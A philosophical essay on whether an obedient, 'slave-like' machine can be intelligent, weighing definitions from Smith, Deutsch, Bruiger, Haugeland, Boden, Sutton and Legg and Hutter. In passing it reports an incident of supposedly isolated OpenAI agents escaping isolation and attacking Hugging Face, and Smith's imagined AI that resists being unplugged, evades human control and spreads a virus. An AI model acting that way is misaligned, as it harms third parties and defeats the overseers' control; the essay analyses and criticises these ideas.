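# Can a Definition of Intelligence Settle What Machines Will Want? The Claim That a Slave-like System Is Unintelligent by Definition

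## The claim and the kinds of definition it can rest on

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a machine that only carries out other people's aims can be intelligent. Some hold that intelligence includes having aims of one's own, so a perfectly obedient machine is not intelligent, however much it can do. Others, including many AI researchers, take intelligence to be skill at reaching goals, no matter who set them. People use these definitions to predict how capable machines will become and whether very capable ones will start to act on their own behalf.

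The blogger Charles Hugh Smith (2025), in *The One True Test of AI Intelligence*, puts the first view bluntly. "A mindless digital slave is not intelligent," he writes, because intelligence is above all agency, which he glosses as having a mind of one's own. He rejects the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person conversing with it cannot tell it from a human, on the ground that doing what an intelligent being does is not the same as being intelligent. His own test is whether an AI can revolt against its masters and destroy itself sooner than obey. Without the rhetoric, the argument has three lines:

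1. Intelligence includes having goals of one's own.
2. A slave-like system has no goals of its own.
3. So a slave-like system is not intelligent.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts lines 1 and 2 has to accept line 3. Line 2 describes a machine, and one could check it by finding out where the machine's goals came from. Line 1 is about intelligence in general. Smith offers no evidence for it and presents it as what the word means, so whether the argument succeeds depends mostly on what sort of statement line 1 is. The term "slave-like" also combines at least three different things.

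### Three features in one word

A system can be slave-like in three ways. It can have assigned goals, meaning that its ultimate goals come from a designer, trainer or user and not from its own choice. It can lack self-regard, meaning that it doesn't value its own survival or welfare for its own sake. And it can be obedient, meaning that it is unable or unwilling to refuse or revise the goals it gets. A thermostat has all three features in a minimal sense, which may be why they feel like a single thing, but other systems can easily have some of them without the others.

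A border collie has assigned goals without the other two features. Breeders selected for the urge to herd, a farmer trained the dog further, and it now herds for the sake of herding, even if there are only children to herd. But it jumps out of the way of cars, and some days it ignores the whistle. A painter who eats and sleeps only because she could not paint otherwise might lack only self-regard. Nobody gave her the project, and she turns down every commission. Few people are like that, but such a person is possible. A conscript may obey every order while wanting above all to get home alive to a life he has planned for himself. He is obedient, but he has plenty of self-regard and his own ultimate goals.

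The three-line argument relies only on the machine's goals being assigned. Disqualifying machines because they obey, or because they do not care about themselves, requires a different first line and a separate case for it. Smith moves between all three criteria. His test concerns obedience, his gloss on agency concerns whose goals the machine pursues, and the "truly intelligent" AI he imagines takes care not to let anyone unplug it. These criteria do not fit together very well, because a machine that blew itself up rather than follow an order would pass his test while showing no attachment to its own survival.

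### Final and instrumental goals

"Goals" in line 2 is also ambiguous, because it can mean final or instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. For example, a commuter usually catches the 7:40 train to get to work, and she goes to work for the pay. The chain continues until it reaches something she wants for itself.

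The AI researcher Pei Wang makes a related distinction in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, dividing a system's goals by source into original goals, which come from outside the system, and derivative goals. Suppose a user asks a travel program for a cheap trip to Lisbon by Friday. The program may adopt the goals of comparing fares from a second airport and finding a bus to that airport, neither of which the user mentioned. So a system whose final goals all came from someone else can still have many goals that nobody gave it. If "goals" includes those, line 2 is false of such a system. The argument therefore works only if "goals" means final goals in both premises: intelligence includes having final goals of one's own, and the slave-like system has none.

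The same distinction applies to survival. If the travel program kept backup copies of itself because it could not book trips once deleted, it would have an instrumental reason to persist, but this would not amount to self-regard.

### Reported, stipulative and real definitions

Suppose first that line 1 is a reported definition, a claim about how people already use the word. David Hitchcock, in *Definition*, a practical guide to defining terms, treats such a definition as a hypothesis that has to explain the usage and fails if it is too narrow or too broad. One dictionary he examines describes a clock as an instrument not designed for wearing or carrying about, which is too narrow because people talk about travel alarm clocks. Another dictionary's wording is too broad because it also fits watches, which people do not call clocks. Dictionary makers check definitions this way against collections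 that can hold 14 billion occurrences of words.

As a report of how AI researchers talk, line 1 does badly. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered researchers' definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), and many of them come down to achieving goals across a range of environments, with no condition about whose goals they are. One asks for flexibility when the goals change, which would suit a good servant. (These are definitions and not samples of speech, and Hitchcock's primary evidence is what people do with a word when they talk to each other. So the collection is suggestive and no more.)

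Everyday usage is harder to judge. Henry Bauer, in *"Artificial intelligence" (AI) is an oxymoron*, points out that "intelligence" originally named a human quality. Humans have both skills and wants, as do the animals people call clever, so speakers never had to decide which of the two the word named. Older usage therefore cannot settle whether something with skills but no wants is intelligent. The word may also now have two senses. Hitchcock allows that an apparent counterexample to a definition may belong to a different sense of the word, in which case both reports can be correct.

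A stipulative definition is another matter, because its author announces how she will use a word and makes no claim about anyone else's usage. Hitchcock calls such definitions neither true nor false, though they can be wise or unwise. World Bank researchers set the line for extreme poverty at $1.90 a day in 2011 prices. It would be odd to ask whether that is what "extreme poverty" really means. The sensible question is whether the line helps anyone to track poverty across countries. (Between reporting and stipulating lies explication, in which someone replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one and asks others to judge it by its usefulness.)

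The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) has a purer example, which uses the invented word "raimex" to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational without examining one, but the definition doesn't show whether any exist. If Smith stipulates that only things with final goals of their own will count as intelligent, line 3 becomes certain in the same way and gives us roughly as little information about the world.

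Smith is free to stipulate a meaning within his own post. But according to Hitchcock, a writer who lays down a meaning for everyone else, without any authority to do so, is advocating a position and owes people reasons for it. Words like "true" and "real" are often a sign of this. Hitchcock says that insisting on one of several rival definitions of "true freedom" proves nothing, and he compares it to a small child stamping its feet. Smith writes about "true intelligence" and "truly intelligent AI" throughout. He is open about his purpose, however, which is to show that people love AI only as a slave that makes them rich. That moral complaint could be fair whatever "intelligence" means.

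The last possibility is that line 1 is a real definition, a claim about what a thing is. The usual example is "Water is H2O". People used the word "water" competently for centuries without knowing any chemistry, so the formula doesn't describe what they meant by it. Nor could chemists simply stipulate the formula. They had to investigate water itself, and they would have been wrong if its composition had turned out to be different.

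Line 1 is at its most interesting when someone means it like this. The claim is then that anyone who studies intelligence closely enough will find self-chosen goals at the bottom of it, as chemists found hydrogen and oxygen in water. The physicist David Deutsch defends a view of roughly this kind. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) contains a more cautious relative of it: general intelligence begins before any problem-solving, with the forming of the problem, so an intelligence confined to given goals can hardly be fully general. (Which still leaves the confined system with quite a lot of intelligence.)

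A real definition can fail in ways that a stipulation cannot. If engineers built a system that could do everything intelligent beings do, and all its final goals were assigned, that would count heavily against line 1. A defender who replied that the system was not *really* intelligent, but could not name anything else it lacked, would be stipulating again. There may also be no single thing to discover. Bauer thinks that people can recognise intelligence but cannot objectively define it, and if he is right, intelligence has no equivalent of H2O.

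### From "not intelligent" to "not capable"

People care about the argument mainly because line 3 seems to imply either that a slave-like machine cannot do much or that a truly intelligent one will want things for itself.

Bauer takes the first route. Human aims and desires are also feelings, he argues, and he asks what it could possibly mean for a machine to "want" something. He concludes that machines cannot equal what people achieve by thinking, and that AI is a bubble on its way to bursting. (The boom may of course end badly for financial reasons, which he also discusses. Investors can lose money on machines that work.) Applied to slave-like systems, the inference adds two lines to the argument:

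4. What is not intelligent cannot do much.
5. So a slave-like system cannot do much.

If we replace the word "intelligent" with its definition, line 3 means that the system has no final goals of its own. Line 5 then follows only if line 4 means that anything without final goals of its own cannot do much. That is a large factual claim, and nobody has argued for it. It is already false for some tasks, such as chess, where the best programs beat every human player without having chosen winning as their aim. Line 4 sounds like common sense only because readers take "not intelligent" in a more usual sense, something like "bad at working things out". Line 4 is close to a truism in that sense, but lines 1 to 3 did not establish that slave-like systems are bad at working things out. The argument uses "intelligent" in two different senses, a mistake that logicians call equivocation.

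Hitchcock describes a similar accident in statistics. Statisticians call a difference "significant" when it is probably not due to chance, so with a large enough sample even a trivial difference is significant. Newspaper readers then assume the difference is important.

Smith avoids this mistake, since his mindless slave can guide a missile, develop addictive snacks and rig a casino. The computer scientist Peter Denning, whose argument appears in SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, calls today's machines unintelligent but also warns that they may create serious dangers. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a parallel point about consciousness in Nautilus' *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn’t Human-Like?* (2026). The interviewer asked him about an incident in which some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them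 attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. He answered that systems like these can do extraordinary things without being close to conscious. Inner experience differs from having goals of one's own, but in both cases a machine can do just as much whether or not we call it intelligent or conscious.

One way to notice the mistake is to replace the word "intelligent". In *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, Stuart Armstrong finds that "intelligence" has too many connotations. He keeps the word because it is well established, but treats "intelligent agent" as a synonym for "efficient agent". He cares whether the agent can achieve its goals in general situations, not whether its inner workings match some definition of intelligence. With "efficient" in place of "intelligent", the inference becomes "this machine has no final goals of its own, so it is inefficient", which hardly anyone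 would accept without evidence.

The second inference leads to alarm instead of dismissal. Smith predicts that a truly intelligent AI would see humans as duplicitous, evade their control and infect the global network with a virus that freezes it. Line 1 supports only the much weaker claim that *if* a machine deserves to be called "intelligent", it has final goals of its own. It leaves open whether anyone will build such a machine, and Smith does introduce his as a thought experiment. Ordinary progress need not produce one either. When engineers call a new model more intelligent, they usually mean that it solves more problems, and on Smith's definition a machine could keep solving more problems forever without becoming intelligent. A machine's own goals also need not be about itself, as in the painter's case. Smith reaches his prediction by adding to his definition as he goes, with a moral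 imperative in one sentence and some self-awareness in another.

Others have used definitions to reassure. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that it is "impossible by definition" for a chess program to seek victory by means outside its search space (the range of options within which its programmers defined its goal), because the goal has no meaning there. The conclusion is surely right about ordinary chess programs, but that is because their programmers let them output only chess moves. How people define a goal affects what they will count as pursuing it, but it doesn't limit what a machine with network access will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left the space in which OpenAI thought it had isolated them.

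In *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, Alessandro Morari (2026) argues that the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making them is its only goal, is a logical contradiction. He denies having picked a definition that guarantees this result. He starts from a fairly standard definition of intelligence, the capacity to pursue goals effectively through adaptive action in complex environments. He argues that a system would need an accurate model of the world to do this on a global scale. The model would have to include the system itself and everything it depends on, and concern for those surroundings would follow.

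That is mostly an argument about what powerful machines require. Evidence about machines could count for or against it, so "logical contradiction" is too strong a term for what it could establish. Morari does rely on his definition when he answers the objection that a system might know what is ethical and still not act on it. He replies that intelligence includes integrating knowledge into action, so such a system is by definition not fully intelligent. Even if we accept that definition, the system keeps every ability it had before, and people who feared it have no less reason to.

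## The case that intelligence requires goals of one's own

Smith gives no argument for his first line, that intelligence includes having goals of one's own. Other writers have argued for it, or for something that sounds like it, but they disagree about what makes a goal one's own. David Deutsch looks at whether a thinker can revise its goals, while writers who start from living things look at whom the goals benefit. The computer scientist Richard Sutton calls having a goal the essence of intelligence, but he does not mind where the goal comes from.

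### Deutsch on fixed objectives

Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), starts with imitation. Early humans learned to make fire by watching their elders, but a child who sees a man cut a groove in a piece of wood has to work out what the groove is for before she can usefully copy him. She can't see the answer, so she has to guess, and since most guesses are wrong at first, she also needs ways of criticising them. Deutsch follows the philosopher of science Karl Popper in holding that all new knowledge comes from guessing and criticism. On this view, Bayesian updating, in which a reasoner shifts probability between hypotheses in response to evidence, is not enough, because it can only adjust or choose among guesses that someone has already made.

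He thinks the same is true of aims. People seek understanding by searching through a space of ideas, but the search has no predetermined objective, because no test can certify an explanation as true or even probably true. People invent objectives during the search and keep improving them, as they do with their other ideas. An AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with the breadth of human mental ability) must be able to explore the whole space, but a program that cannot change its objective cannot reach some ideas it may turn out to need.

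Deutsch's example is chess. Each position leads to a finite tree of possible continuations, and a chess program searches for a branch that ends in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. The tree is far too big to search in full, and according to Deutsch, every improvement since Alan Turing designed the first such program in 1948 has come from confining the search more tightly to promising branches. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose not to, abandon a winning line for a more interesting one, invent a new game, or take an idea for its next move from an unrelated interest. The chess program can have none of these ideas, and Deutsch regards this inability as what enables it to play chess, rather than as a flaw.

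Elementary introductions to computing describe the computer as TOM, a "Totally Obedient Moron". Deutsch thinks this fits every program to date, because none of them has any idea what it is doing or why. He wants an AGI to be DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application", and thinks that adding functions to TOM will never produce one. Deutsch and Siskin write more bluntly in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* that AI, considered as a computer program, is the opposite of AGI. Engineers usually define a testable objective and train a program to meet it, but nobody can set a test for disobedience. Deutsch illustrates the problem by imagining disobedience as a compulsory school subject. Engineers would therefore have to abandon their usual method, and Deutsch offers little to replace it beyond the remark that making an AGI is more like raising a child than like programming.

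Of the three slave-like features, then, Deutsch rules out assigned goals only if the system cannot revise them, and obedience only if it cannot refuse. His AGI may comply or rebel when someone threatens it. It could also serve willingly, and would still be a thinker if it examined its instructions, found them good and carried them out for years. Self-regard plays no part in the argument, so DATA might revise its goals until it cared about nothing except prime numbers.

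Deutsch's argument rests partly on definition. He says he will "reserve the term 'thinking'" for processes that can create understanding, by which he means explanatory knowledge. This stipulation is unusually explicit, but it excludes much that most people would call clever. In *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about a cat that climbs on to a countertop and jumps at a door handle without ever having seen another cat do it. Deutsch saw no creativity in this. He said a wolf chasing a rabbit also has to get round a pattern of trees it has never met before, and can do so because of the vast amount of knowledge in its genes. People telling scary stories about wolves around a campfire need far less sophisticated programming, he said, but they are being creative.

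His reason is that the wolf's program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. Taken literally, this doesn't distinguish the wolf from an AGI, because he allows in his essay that an AGI might be a deterministic program, and two copies of such a program would also act identically in the same circumstances. He presumably means that the wolf inherited its knowledge rather than creating it.

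Deutsch makes another, less obvious stipulation when he describes the capability of an AGI as seeking a better goal under unknown constraints. By that definition, a system that cannot change its goal is not an AGI, and the chess example only illustrates the definition.

But Deutsch also makes the empirical claim that the more someone forces a person's creativity into a "monomaniacal channel", the worse that person copes with unforeseen difficulties. In principle, one could test this by giving the same surprises to two equally able systems, one with a fixed final goal and one free to revise its own. The result would matter a lot to Deutsch's argument, because this claim is why he expects enslaved AGIs to make poor weapons.

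His evidence comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people had brains that were capable of innovation and hardly innovated. Deutsch thinks their cultures punished novelty so relentlessly that by adulthood nobody could even aspire to anything new, and that such cultures had in effect reduced people to AIs. This is indirect evidence at best. Nobody can observe those minds, and small populations might explain some of the stasis. (Deutsch grants that population matters, but he denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, and offers ancient Athens as a counterexample.)

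The larger difficulty is that these cultures, as he describes them, suppressed new methods as well as new aims. A child who has learned to dread all new behaviour won't find a better way to make fire, even if she is free to choose her ultimate goals. A fixed final goal need not suppress new methods. A woman who wants above all to cure her son's illness may take up biochemistry, dispute the textbooks and discard one theory after another, all because her goal doesn't change.

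Deutsch's argument is weakest where it assumes that fixing a system's goal limits the ideas it can consider. Chess programs make this look plausible because their designers fixed the goal and also confined the program to chess moves. A system with only its goal fixed could still consider giving up, and understand why others would, without doing it, just as a loyal friend can understand betrayal.

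Besides, many of the objectives that people revise during an inquiry are instrumental, and a program can revise those too. Patel's *Richard Sutton* (2025) is an interview with one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Sutton said he admires AlphaZero, a game-playing program that will sacrifice material in chess for a better position. AlphaZero learned from experience, without using human knowledge, that a position can be worth more than a bishop. Its final goal was still the one its makers had given it, which was to win.

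Deutsch could answer that understanding, unlike chess, has no test of success. A program can count its wins, but a scientist has no score that measures whether she has moved closer to the truth, and a program trained to raise a score will learn to raise it whether or not it understands more. This is a serious point about how engineers train machines, but it is a stronger objection to fixed tests than to fixed goals. For centuries, physicists have wanted to know what matter is made of. They had no test that would show they had finished, yet they made progress without having to change that goal.

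Deutsch thinks that a stream of external rewards and punishments would be poison to an AGI if it dominated the AGI's decisions. Sutton expects otherwise. On a panel that AIhub published, someone suggested to him that an agent which tries to maximise reward in some general setting will become generally intelligent, and he agreed that this was "not unfair". No definition of "thinking" can decide between them. AI systems that do research under assigned goals would provide better evidence than prehistory, provided that people say beforehand which difficulties would take creativity to overcome. Otherwise a sceptic can always say that the latest success didn't take creativity.

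### The argument from living things

Until recently, every known intelligent thing was alive, and living things act for their own sake. Dan Bruiger (2021) builds an argument on this in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* An organism is autopoietic, meaning that its chief product is itself. It has to keep drawing on its surroundings to stay in existence, so what happens there matters to it. A machine is allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself, for someone else. A guided missile may seek a goal, but only the people who built or launched it care whether it gets there. Bruiger (2018) had already concluded, in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, that an AI without an organism's autonomy shows only its programmers' priorities. In the later paper he adds that the tool's intelligence is the programmer's as well.

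He uses training as an example. A trainer can reward an animal because the animal already has needs and preferences. A machine has none, so in his view rewards could make no difference to it, and it can only do what people tell it to.

If the argument works, neither a system without self-regard nor a tool with assigned goals has intelligence of its own. Bruiger also predicts that an agent with its own intelligence would not be obedient. He writes that a human slave's goal is to live, however devoted the slave may be to the master, and that artificial agents would be no different.

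The argument does not require an organism to choose its goals, however. Foxes want to live because natural selection left only creatures that behave in ways that keep themselves or their kind going, not because they decided to. A bacterium therefore has goals of its own in Bruiger's sense, whereas Deutsch holds that not even a wolf thinks. If DATA did come to care only about prime numbers, it would pass Deutsch's test and fail Bruiger's. Even an animal's goals do not always serve the animal itself. Bruiger says that an organism's purposes primarily concern its own well-being "or that of its kind", and he needs the last phrase to cover cases such as the honeybee, which usually dies after stinging a bear.

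The first problem with Bruiger's argument is his definition of intelligence, in biological terms, as the ability to survive. He accepts that this makes every living thing intelligent by tautology, which would include moss. He admits that this sounds trivial but thinks it important, because people formed their concept of intelligence by dealing with organisms. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that the concept applies only to organisms. Under this definition, moss has intelligence of its own and a chess program has none, which is no longer what most people wanted to know about either.

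Bruiger anticipates the comparison with flight, which people knew only in animals until they built aeroplanes. He replies that flying involves more than aerodynamics, since birds and aeroplanes also share an intent to get from one place to another, and that this intent is a creature's motive. But the plane still flies even if the motive belongs to its passengers and designers.

A system's skill can likewise be its own even when its goal came from its makers. AlphaZero's makers gave it the goal of winning, but they could not have found its moves. Bruiger partly concedes this in the 2018 essay, where he says that neural networks organise themselves in ways their designers can no longer track, and so fall ambiguously between tool and agent.

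In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that alters the program's later behaviour whether or not anything in the program values it. Bruiger can fairly say that the reward does not *matter* to the machine, but that claim is about what the machine has at stake and doesn't settle how much the machine can do.

In *Review of John Haugland's Artificial Intelligence*, John McCarthy (1987) gives the standard reply of AI researchers to arguments from biology, which is that they consider it inessential whether electronics or neurochemistry implements the intelligence. If it turned out that hormones settle some human decisions, he would consider adding a simulation of the hormones to the program. This answers anyone who believes that only flesh can think, but it does not quite answer Bruiger, who objects to how machines are organised rather than what they are made of. Bruiger can at least conceive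 of an artificial agent that maintained itself.

Bruiger's case is better without the definition. He grants that engineers can make goal-seeking tools steadily more reliable, that a self-driving car only has to reach a desired statistical standard, and that in many situations an agent would have no advantage. But finding problems worth solving is a different skill from solving them. A fully autonomous intelligence would have to decide for itself how to divide up the world and reason about it, and he asks what basis it could have for this other than its own preferences. If there is no other basis, a tool with general ability may be a contradiction in terms, as he suspects.

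Another basis for judging relevance is the assigned goal itself, which can work as well as a goal of the system's own if it is rich enough. A program looking for a cheap trip, for example, attends to fares and ignores the colour of the aircraft because of what the user wants. Whether people can specify rich enough goals has to be tested.

### Haugeland and Boden on caring

The philosopher John Haugeland said that computers don't give a damn. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, explains the remark as meaning that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense of experience diminishing or enlarging that self. The remark follows some examples of language that is hard for a machine to understand. In one of them, a man called Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, he pulls until it suddenly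 comes loose, and he lands on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader has to keep track of how things look to Khoja. Haugeland also seems to think that some kinds of understanding require a reader with something to lose, which would rule out a system without self-regard.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland used "giving a damn" in a different sense than he had before. He said that no one could be a scientist without caring whether theory and observation agree, and that when great effort fails to remove a conflict between them, scientists have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. This kind of caring is not about oneself. It also doesn't change a scientist's final goals, because she abandons her theory to describe the world correctly,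 which is what she wanted all along.

The interview also bears on Bruiger's question about what to attend to. Haugeland recalled an example from 1960. To translate "The box was in the pen", a program has to interpret "pen" as a playpen, because a typical box will not fit inside a fountain pen. The program may have the sizes of all three objects on file and still fail to identify size as the relevant fact. AI researchers struggled with this for at least a generation, with results Haugeland called dismal. He blamed the method of manipulating symbols by explicit rules, but did not know of any argument that the problem was unsolvable in principle. His caution was justified, since language models now handle such sentences routinely, even though they have nothing at stake in boxes or pens.

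In the interview, Haugeland says that people can choose whether to follow the rules they are given, but a computer cannot refuse to execute whichever well-formed program has the highest priority. He believes that the deepest essence of humanity is the ability to distinguish what one is told to do from what one ought to do. This standard disqualifies obedient systems, whatever their goals and whether or not they care about themselves. The philosopher Alva Noë makes a more sweeping claim in *Rage against the machine*: "To think is to resist – something no machine does."

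Haugeland's own remarks in the same conversation support an objection to his argument. The philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following rules written in English. He would not understand a word, and he concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese either. Haugeland replies that nobody expected the part that follows the rules to understand Chinese; they hoped the whole system would. The same reasoning applies to refusal. A processor executes whatever code has priority, much as neurons do whatever their chemistry dictates, but neither fact shows whether the whole system can turn down an instruction, and chatbots turn down requests every day.

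He could say that a chatbot which refuses is only following a higher-priority rule from its trainers. But he calls the same suggestion about people who refuse out of love, faith or conscience "absurd, and even vile". He may be right, but calling it that is not an argument, and without one, the difference between a person's refusal and a machine's depends on his being "quite confident" that machines cannot take responsibility.

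Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, agrees with Smith that machines lack self-regard, but she does not infer that they are stupid. On her view, a machine could be very clever without needing anything. The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) quotes her as writing that robots "certainly won't want to" take over, because a computer's goals are "empty of feeling". The lines come from Aeon magazine in 2018. According to the subtitle of Boden's *Robot says*, the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, rather than a lack of smarts. Editors often write subtitles, but this one fits the lines in the obituary.

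Boden's claim that computers can't have needs is harder to defend than the claim that they don't. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018), a response to the lecture behind the essay, accepts that no current computer has anything that is really the same as human motivation. But it finds no convincing account in Boden of why human motives are special or why computers could not have them. Bruiger's work suggests one: needs come from having to keep oneself going. In that case, a machine that had to work for its own electricity would have needs in a fairly literal sense, and Boden could say only that computers don't have needs yet. She could insist that a low battery is not hunger, since the machine would run short of power without minding. That would defend her claim about wanting, but it doesn't tell us what a machine that minds nothing might do.

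### Sutton and McCarthy on having a goal

Sutton told Patel that a system without goals merely behaves and is nothing special. He follows McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world.

His reason is that a learner must be able to tell, in ordinary life, whether it did the right thing, and nothing counts as right unless the learner has a goal. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides this feedback. Sutton describes a life as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards, and intelligence as changing the actions to increase the rewards. Distant goals then create nearer ones. A program learning chess continually predicts whether it will win. When it takes a piece, the prediction goes up, and this rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks someone who starts a company hoping to be rich in ten years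 learns from signs of progress in the same way.

Sutton thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fail this test. They learn by predicting the next word or fragment of a word in a text. Patel proposed that prediction was their goal. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a goal has to be about changing the world and that predicting incoming words does not influence them.

None of this excludes a system because its goals were assigned, because it lacks self-regard or because it is obedient. When Patel asked what the reward should be for a general learner, Sutton answered that the reward function is arbitrary. In chess it is winning, and for a squirrel it might have to do with nuts. He would also reward a system for coming to understand its environment better. A designer would be assigning that goal too, even though it resembles a goal of the system's own. Patel also brought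 up AI systems that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton allowed that they can have the goal of finding a proof. He remarked that they are in some way *given* that goal, but he did not treat this as a reason to deny that they have it.

A system can have a goal that is not its own, just as a courier has a parcel that is not hers, although "having" often suggests ownership. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, noted that under McCarthy's definition the goals need not be the agent's own, so "an intelligent servant is quite conceivable". The comments also include the complaint that Sutton confuses intelligence with life, since bacteria pursue food and avoid hazards without being intelligent. Sutton's gloss that something is intelligent if it can achieve goals invites this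 complaint. McCarthy's more careful wording ties intelligence to computation, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar uses very little computation, so it has very little intelligence.

Sutton's harder problem is to say when a system has a goal at all. Andy Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 note in which Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Sutton's answer, borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we should think of a system as having a goal when doing so helps us understand its behaviour. By this test, it makes no difference who assigned the goal or whether the system cares about it.

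Sutton's 2016 answer fits badly with what he later told Patel about language models. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix a bug, and watches it run the program, read the error message and try again, will usually find it useful to think of it as trying to fix the bug. Sutton could say that this behavior comes from later training, in which developers reward the model for results, and that training on prediction alone gave it no goal. That seems reasonable, but it also means that assigning a goal to a machine turns it from a mimic into something intelligent, which is nearly the reverse of Smith's view.

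Sutton thinks that AI, or humans augmented by it, will inevitably succeed humanity as we know it. He bases this on four premises rather than on his definition of intelligence: nobody is in a position to decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power. The last premise is an empirical claim, and someone could doubt it while fully accepting McCarthy's definition.

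### Judging the goals one is given

For both Sutton and McCarthy, a system can be highly intelligent while pursuing a pointless goal. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call the assumption behind this the instrumentality thesis. It holds that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and that being good at achieving ends differs in kind from being good at judging which ends matter. They find this assumption throughout discussions of AGI and sketch an alternative in which judging which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. A machine with this ability could judge for itself the goals that people assign to it, and whether or how to resist the bad ones.

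This view comes closer than Deutsch's or Bruiger's to what bothers people about the perfect servant, who would cover the planet in paperclips as carefully as it would cure malaria. The view allows assigned goals if the system has examined them and found them worthwhile, and it doesn't require the system to care about itself. It also allows a mild form of obedience. A civil servant who writes a memo against a policy and then carries it out has nothing wrong with her judgement, whether or not she was right to go along.

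Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard intelligence as a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Every definition of it therefore carries somebody's values, and they do not claim to have discovered what intelligence really is. Choosing between the two conceptions means choosing whether to want machines that are completely subservient or machines that work with people to decide what is worth doing. In a footnote, they warn that it is bad practice to settle open empirical questions through definitions, referring to the question of whether machines need humanlike processes to get humanlike results. The warning applies equally to using the paper's own definition to prove that subservient machines cannot do much.

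The difficulty with the alternative is saying what makes a goal worthwhile. If the standard is the system's other goals, then judging a goal means checking that it fits with them, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning. If the standard is what people value, a servant could be superb at applying it. A good butler can tell which of his employer's plans the employer will regret without sharing any of the employer's tastes. Judging goals takes more than skill at reaching them only if some goals are worth pursuing whatever anyone wants. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call maximising paperclips "patently not worthwhile" as a final goal, and nearly everyone would agree, but they do not defend a standard of that sort.

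Their argument about democracy is better. Following the philosophers John Dewey and Elizabeth Anderson, they hold that many public problems do not come with a fixed set of preferences to satisfy. People have to work out together what to aim for, and they revise their decisions when they see the consequences. One example they cite is community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the local forests, but some groups allowed only one member per household, custom favoured male representatives, and meetings clashed with the women's household tasks. Leaving the women out made the groups less fair and less effective against deforestation.

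A machine that very skillfully pursued the goals agreed on at those meetings would still have pursued the wrong goals. That is a good reason to want machines that can question their instructions. It is less clearly a reason to think they need final goals of their own, because a machine told to serve everyone who depended on the forest would have had a strong reason to ask who was missing from the meetings.

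## Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence

McCarthy's definition ties intelligence to achieving goals, but it gives no way to tell whether a dog is more intelligent than a chess program. Legg and Hutter (2007) try to supply such a measure in *Universal Intelligence*. They count McCarthy's definition among those closest to their own, which they turn into an equation that scores every possible agent between 0 and 1. Because the equation is exact, a reader can find the step that introduces someone else's goals and check whether any earlier step required them.

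### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter begin with psychology, choosing ten definitions of intelligence that they think share an outlook. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about judgement and adapting to circumstances, W. V. Bingham about solving new problems, and David Wechsler about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment. In all ten definitions, an individual deals with its surroundings. It can do well or badly, which implies a goal, and it has to learn, which implies that it didn't know everything in advance. From this they derive a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

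This has a weakness as a reported definition, because Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions for their similarity. The agreement among them is therefore not much evidence about experts in general. Legg and Hutter also discuss some definitions that look different. One, which 52 experts signed, lists abilities such as reasoning, planning and thinking abstractly. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent without those abilities would do badly in many environments, so their own definition covers them implicitly, along with any useful abilities that humans lack. They are more critical of Lewis Terman's "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", which they think only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking.

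The sentence does not specify whose goals count. Robert Sternberg, one of the ten, defines intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". He clearly means a person's own aims, since he mentions people who want good grades or want to be basketball players or musicians. Legg and Hutter say only that goals may vary between individuals.

### Reward as a way of setting goals

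In the formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward signal, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. The agent replies with an action. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. A player who noticed that the coins were heavily biased might do better by switching to none or two.

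The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each next observation and reward in the same way. The framework does not specify how either one works internally, so π could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons.

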